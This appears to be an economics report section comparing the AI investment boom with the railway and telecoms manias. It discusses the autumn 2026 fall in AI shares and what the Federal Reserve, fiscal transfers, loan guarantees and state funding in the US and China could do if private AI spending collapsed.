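Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reports that Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's BIS paper compares AI with earlier manias for canals, railways and internet companies. British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms around 2000 are especially useful comparisons because both left large networks behind. The figures below are approximate.

| | British railways | American telecoms |
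|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | £44 million in 1847 | $118 billion in 2000 |
| Share of GDP | 7% | 1.2% |
| Main financing | Shares that investors paid for in instalments | Shares, bonds, bank loans and loans from equipment makers |
| Fall in investment | About three quarters in four years | About half in three years |
| Recovery | Next large boom in the mid-1860s | Still below the 2000 level in 2022, in cash terms |
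| What stayed in use | Most of the lines | Fibre-optic cables and the ducts that hold them |

Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in the United States at 1.8 per cent of GDP in 2026, already a larger share than in the telecoms boom but a much smaller one than in the railway boom.

British railway shares peaked in 1845, two years before railway investment did. Buyers had paid only a small deposit, and companies demanded the rest as construction went on. These later payments kept builders at work after share prices had fallen, but they also forced investors to find cash during a financial crisis. Employment in railway construction then fell from about 257,000 in 1847 to 59,000 in 1850, and railway shares lost roughly two thirds of their value. Poor harvests and a banking crisis also contributed to Britain's downturn.

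Telecoms companies relied more on debt, and many could not repay it. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was then the largest in American history. The United States had only a mild recession in 2001, but unemployment rose from about 4 per cent to more than 6 per cent by mid-2003. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78 per cent and took 15 years to regain its peak.

In both cases, the assets outlasted the companies' troubles. Less than 5 per cent of the new American long-distance fibre was in use soon after the crash, but buyers could acquire it cheaply and wait for internet traffic to grow.

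Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that AI hardware becomes obsolete faster than any earlier infrastructure, and reports that hyperscalers assume servers last only about four to six years. If the compute that a dollar buys rises by 30 per cent a year, a chip left unused from 2026 to 2031 would then compete with new chips offering 3.7 times as much compute per dollar. Buildings and power connections last much longer, but they make up less of the cost.

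Caballero's hopeful case is weaker if AI capital wears out quickly. In the paper's example, capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, so about 86 per cent would remain after three years without investment. If AI capital wears out at 25 per cent a year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only 42 per cent would remain. An AI boom that crossed the threshold would still need steady spending to stay above it.

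### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

American technology shares reached a record on October 6, 2026, then fell for much of the next two months. Subhani (2026) reports in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* that Alphabet's shares dropped 13 per cent after its third-quarter results, even though its revenue had grown 25 per cent. Investors worried about its capital expenditure and negative free cash flow.

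The Democratic Party's victory in the midterm elections in early November added to the pressure by raising the prospect of stricter AI regulation and slower data-centre construction. On November 5, an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2 per cent, and the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller cloud companies to raise money.

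By November 25, the chip index was 43 per cent below its June high, and the Nasdaq-100 index had briefly fallen 20 per cent below its October record. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the selling to the elections, debt-funded construction, proposed tariffs and rising inflation. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that shares in the server maker Dell fell even though the company had raised its yearly forecasts for the third time in 2026.

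In this episode, investors lost confidence in the returns on AI spending. None of these reports attributed that to job losses from automation, and Dell's forecasts suggest that demand for servers was still growing. The episode therefore helps show how much a fall in share prices affects investment and the economy, but it is not evidence that AI has reduced its own funding by automating jobs.

So far, the largest companies do not appear to have cut their plans. In February, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost $950 billion of market value after reporting their results, but they then raised their spending plans further. According to The Decoder, investors value these companies partly for their future AI profits, so cutting spending could hurt their share prices by suggesting that managers had lost faith. But the heaviest selling came after the companies had published their October plans,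 so their results in early 2027 will better show whether it changed those plans.

The economy had not weakened much either. On November 25, in the middle of the sell-off, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reported estimates that the economy was growing at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent in the fourth quarter, slower than in the third quarter but still healthy. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October even as incomes rose by 0.7 per cent, and the saving rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 per cent.

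One month of higher saving is weak evidence of a wealth effect, especially since the worst falls in share prices came later. But according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), richer households, whose wealth had increased as share prices rose, drove most of the third quarter's growth in spending. If the losses reduce consumption, high earners will probably cut back first, while historically low layoffs help other households keep spending.

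## What central banks and governments could replace

When private funding falls, public authorities can replace some of it. The table compares their main tools.

| Tool | What it restores | How fast it works | Whom it reaches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate cuts | Cheap credit | Several months | Borrowers with good credit |
| Transfers | Household spending | Weeks, once a law passes | Households, then shops and advertisers |
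| Guarantees, purchases and public ownership | AI funding itself | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Companies that the government chooses |

### Why the Federal Reserve was raising rates

In September 2026, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, raised its main interest rate to between 3.75 and 4 per cent. This was its first increase in more than three years, according to WYSO's *The Fed raises interest rates for the first time* (2026). The Fed left the rate unchanged in October, but by early December investors were almost certain it would raise the rate again on December 9. Inflation had reached 3.8 per cent in October, above the Fed's 2 per cent target, while unemployment was only 4.0 per cent, according to Gulf News' *Inflation bites*.

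War with Iran and new tariffs caused much of the inflation, but the AI boom added to it. JPMorgan's economists estimated that some memory chips would cost up to 400 per cent more at the end of 2026 than in 2024 (Rugaber, 2026, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*). Apple raised its laptop and iPad prices by about 15 to 25 per cent and blamed demand from data centres.

Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, estimated the effect on core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Computers and video equipment make up 2.4 per cent of the core price index. Their prices fell by 6.5 per cent a year in 2015–2019 but rose by 12.2 per cent in the year to July 2026. The change added

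0.024 × (12.2 + 6.5) = about 0.4 percentage points

Core inflation was 3.3 per cent, so it would have been about 2.9 per cent without this effect. The Fed would have had little room to cut rates even without the AI boom.

AI also affects power and construction costs. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026) estimates that data centres' demand for electricity will add only 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to inflation in 2030, though slow growth in wind and solar power could nearly double that. The Federal Reserve's July *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) mention large increases in steel prices and rising wages for electricians and machinists.

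Officials disagreed in July about whether AI was raising prices beyond a few products. By October, several thought the pressure had spread beyond industries directly affected by data-centre construction, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026). But the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* finds that AI spending has not yet changed total investment much, so shortages of particular goods may still explain most of AI's effect on prices.

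### When the Fed could cut

If AI disappointed and companies stopped building data centres, they would need less memory, steel and electrical work. Inflation would probably fall, and the Fed could cut rates as it did after the dot-com crash, when it lowered its main rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent during 2001. It could not cut by that much from today's level without taking rates below zero.

Rapid displacement would be harder to handle, because companies might keep building data centres, which would keep chips and power expensive, while workers lost their jobs. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (February 2026), Fed governor Lisa Cook warned that rate cuts might not reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. Cheaper credit gives an employer little reason to rehire someone whose work AI does at lower cost. Cook thought education and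 workforce policies might work better.

AI could eventually ease this conflict by making goods and services cheaper to produce. But Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that AI was already raising demand and inflation, while the productivity gains that might lower prices would come later (CNA, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

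### Whom cheaper credit would reach

Economists disagree about how much interest rates affect AI investment. William English, a former Fed economist, thinks companies expect such high returns, and are so keen to beat their rivals, that modest rate rises hardly matter. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, doubts this and points to the jump in riskier companies' borrowing costs since September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Fed’s AI Puzzle*. Both could be right, because Microsoft can fund its investment with its own cash while CoreWeave has to borrow.

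If English is right, small interest-rate cuts would not help much in a slump either. A company that ignores a quarter-point rise because it expects huge profits is unlikely to resume building after a quarter-point cut if it no longer expects them.

Even large interest rate cuts would do little for the weakest borrowers. At 16 per cent interest, the five-year, $1 billion chip loan in the earlier example cost $305 million a year. If the Fed cut rates by two percentage points and the lender passed on the full cut, the annual payments would fall to $291 million. Most of the interest compensates lenders for the risk of default, which a rate cut doesn't remove. After the dot-com crash, telecoms investment fell for three years despite low rates, while cheap mortgages supported housing.

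The Fed can also reduce borrowing costs by buying companies' bonds. In March 2020 it promised to do so, and lending revived before it had bought any. It eventually bought only about $14 billion of corporate bonds and bond funds. The programme mainly covered investment-grade companies and bonds with no more than five years left to run. A similar one could help Amazon or Meta, but not CoreWeave, which is rated below investment grade. The Fed also couldn't use its emergency powers to rescue a single failing lab, because the law has required emergency programmes to have broad eligibility since 2010.

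Higher rates can reduce AI's funding even if AI companies don't respond to them. The Business Times' *Fed sees AI boom adding to inflation headache* reports that economists expect higher rates to hurt small businesses and families who rely on credit. If both spend less, Alphabet and Meta could lose advertising revenue because of the Fed's response to inflation that AI helped cause.

### Replacing lost household spending

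Governments can send people money quickly. In 2020, the first payments of up to $1,200 per adult reached bank accounts about two weeks after Congress approved them. Unemployment benefits need no new law, but in most states they last at most 26 weeks. They also generally exclude people who have never had a job, which matters because AI's clearest effect so far has been on the hiring of young workers.

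In the earlier example, moving $1 trillion a year from wages to owners reduced consumption by $600 billion. If displaced workers spent 90 per cent of any government support, replacing that consumption would cost about $667 billion a year. Equal payments to everyone would cost more, because people who had lost no income would save much of the money. If recipients spent 60 per cent on average, the cost would be $1 trillion.

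President Trump proposed payments on that scale before the midterm elections. He promised $5,000 to each adult citizen if Republicans kept control of Congress, at a cost of more than $1 trillion, according to Reporter.gr's *Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ* (2026). But he proposed a single payment, whereas the wages in the example disappear every year.

Transfers could cause less inflation after mass automation than they do in an economy with shortages. If companies could produce as much as before with fewer workers, the payments would buy goods that might otherwise go unsold. However, the payments would not relieve a shortage of electricity or memory chips.

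### The federal budget and its reliance on wages

The US government already borrows heavily. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it spent $7.4 trillion, including $1.05 trillion on net interest, and collected $5.4 trillion (Ma, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day*, 2026). Federal debt held by the public reached 100 per cent of GDP, its highest level since 1946 (IBTimes UK, *US Debt Surges 105% in a Decade to $40.2T*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, expects it to reach 120 per cent in 2036. Total federal debt, which includes money the government owes to its own funds, is already about 125 per cent of GDP.

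More than $10 trillion of the debt falls due within a year, so each extra percentage point of interest on that part would cost about $100 billion a year. The government could still finance a short burst of support, as it did in 2020, when the deficit was nearly 15 per cent of GDP, compared with about 6 per cent in 2026. Permanent support would be harder to finance.

Automation could also reduce tax revenue. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that individual income taxes will provide 49 per cent of federal revenue in 2026, payroll taxes 33 per cent and corporate income taxes only 7 per cent. Income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, but wages are its largest source.

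Suppose the government collects 30 cents from each dollar of wages, 16 in income tax and 14 in payroll tax. It collects 21 cents from each dollar of taxable profit, the current corporate rate. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they start using it. The table ignores state taxes and assumes companies pay no extra dividends.

| What happens to $1 trillion | Taxable profit ($bn) | Federal tax ($bn) | Revenue lost ($bn) |
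|---|---|---|---|
| Workers earn it as wages | – | 300 | – |
| Companies keep it as cash | 1,000 | 210 | 90 |
| Companies spend $600bn of it on chips and deduct the cost at once | 400 | 84 | 216 |
| The same, but they deduct the cost over five years | 880 | 185 | 115 |
| The same, with a 34% tax rate | 880 | 299 | 1 |

The government loses the most tax revenue when companies put their new profits into AI equipment. Deducting the full cost of chips immediately partly delays tax, because the company can't deduct that cost in later years. But a company that buys more chips every year can keep postponing much of its tax. In fiscal 2026, corporate tax receipts were lower than the CBO had forecast even though technology companies made large profits, and these deductions are probably one reason.

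Transfers would cost $667 billion, much more than the $90 billion to $216 billion of lost tax revenue. Together they would raise the deficit from 6.2 per cent of GDP to roughly 9 per cent.

A tax on AI sales alone would have to be very high to make up the lost revenue. At the earlier price of 20 cents per dollar of wages replaced, recovering even $90 billion would require a 45 per cent tax on AI sales. That would take more than half of the gross profit that could otherwise pay for compute. A tax on all profits could raise the same amount at a much lower rate, because the companies that use AI keep most of the savings. An automation tax would also raise money, but it would raise less if it slowed automation. A dividend tax would spare the profits that companies reinvest in AI, but it would raise little while they reinvested most of their profits.

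Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argues that 3 per cent economic growth would bring the debt under control. Phillip Swagel, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts it because growth also raises wages, which increases Social Security benefits, and tends to push up interest rates. If the gains from AI went mostly to profits, Social Security costs would rise less, but payroll tax revenue would also rise less.

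### Paying for AI directly

A loan guarantee could help AI companies faster than a recovery in household spending. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon said OpenAI was not seeking one, and Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other frontier labs could replace one that failed.

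In October 2025 OpenAI urged the government to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. Such a credit reduces the cost of building but does not protect lenders if the builder defaults.

A guarantee would help risky borrowers most. If it reduced the interest rate on $100 billion of five-year chip loans from 16 to 5.75 per cent, the borrowers would save about $6.9 billion a year. The government would bear the risk instead of the lenders. If 5 per cent of the loans defaulted each year and the government recovered 40 per cent of what those borrowers owed, it would lose about $3 billion a year.

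The US government has given technology companies some direct support, but the amounts are small compared with private investment:

- **Ownership:** In August 2025, it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had already awarded. The four largest hyperscalers spend that much in less than five days.
- **Loans:** In November 2025, it lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply power to Microsoft.
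- **Purchases:** In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

France's public investment bank also owns shares in the AI lab Mistral. Governments can pay for such stakes from taxes or borrowing, whereas Gulf state funds depend more on oil income.

### Chinese state funding

China's government pays for a much larger share of the country's AI investment. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would invest 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, including about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government. The government's part was most of the Chinese total, but about a seventh of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested in 2025.

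Much of China's state support goes to chipmaking. In 2024, the finance ministry, state-owned banks and other public investors set up the third phase of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). In 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years for AI companies and their suppliers.

Chinese officials can keep funding projects that private investors would abandon, which protects AI from a loss of investor confidence but can also waste money. In 2022, the authorities investigated several managers of the chip fund for suspected corruption. State funding still depends on the economy. Local governments' income from land sales fell by more than 40 per cent between 2021 and 2024 as the property market declined, leaving them less to spend.

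### Rivalry and voters in a downturn

Competition with China gives the United States a reason to support AI in a slump. If American labs cut back while Chinese state banks kept lending, Congress might treat AI as a matter of national defence. At the height of the Moon race in the mid-1960s, NASA spent about 0.7 per cent of GDP a year. The same share today would be roughly $225 billion, more than four times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 but less than 40 per cent of all AI investment in the United States. Spending on that scale could keep frontier research going, but it probably would not sustain the wider construction boom.

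Voters could object to public funding, especially if AI had cost them their jobs. Lichtenberg reports that measures restricting data centres passed in 44 places in November 2026. In a survey that summer, 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre nearby. But people can oppose a local data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, and few of these voters had lost work to AI, so the votes are only indirect evidence of how displaced workers would view public funding.

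The 2008 financial crisis suggests that anger does not always prevent a rescue. The House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion plan to support banks, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Supporters could argue then that saving the banks would protect jobs. That argument would be much harder to make to workers replaced by AI, since public money for more AI might put others out of work too.
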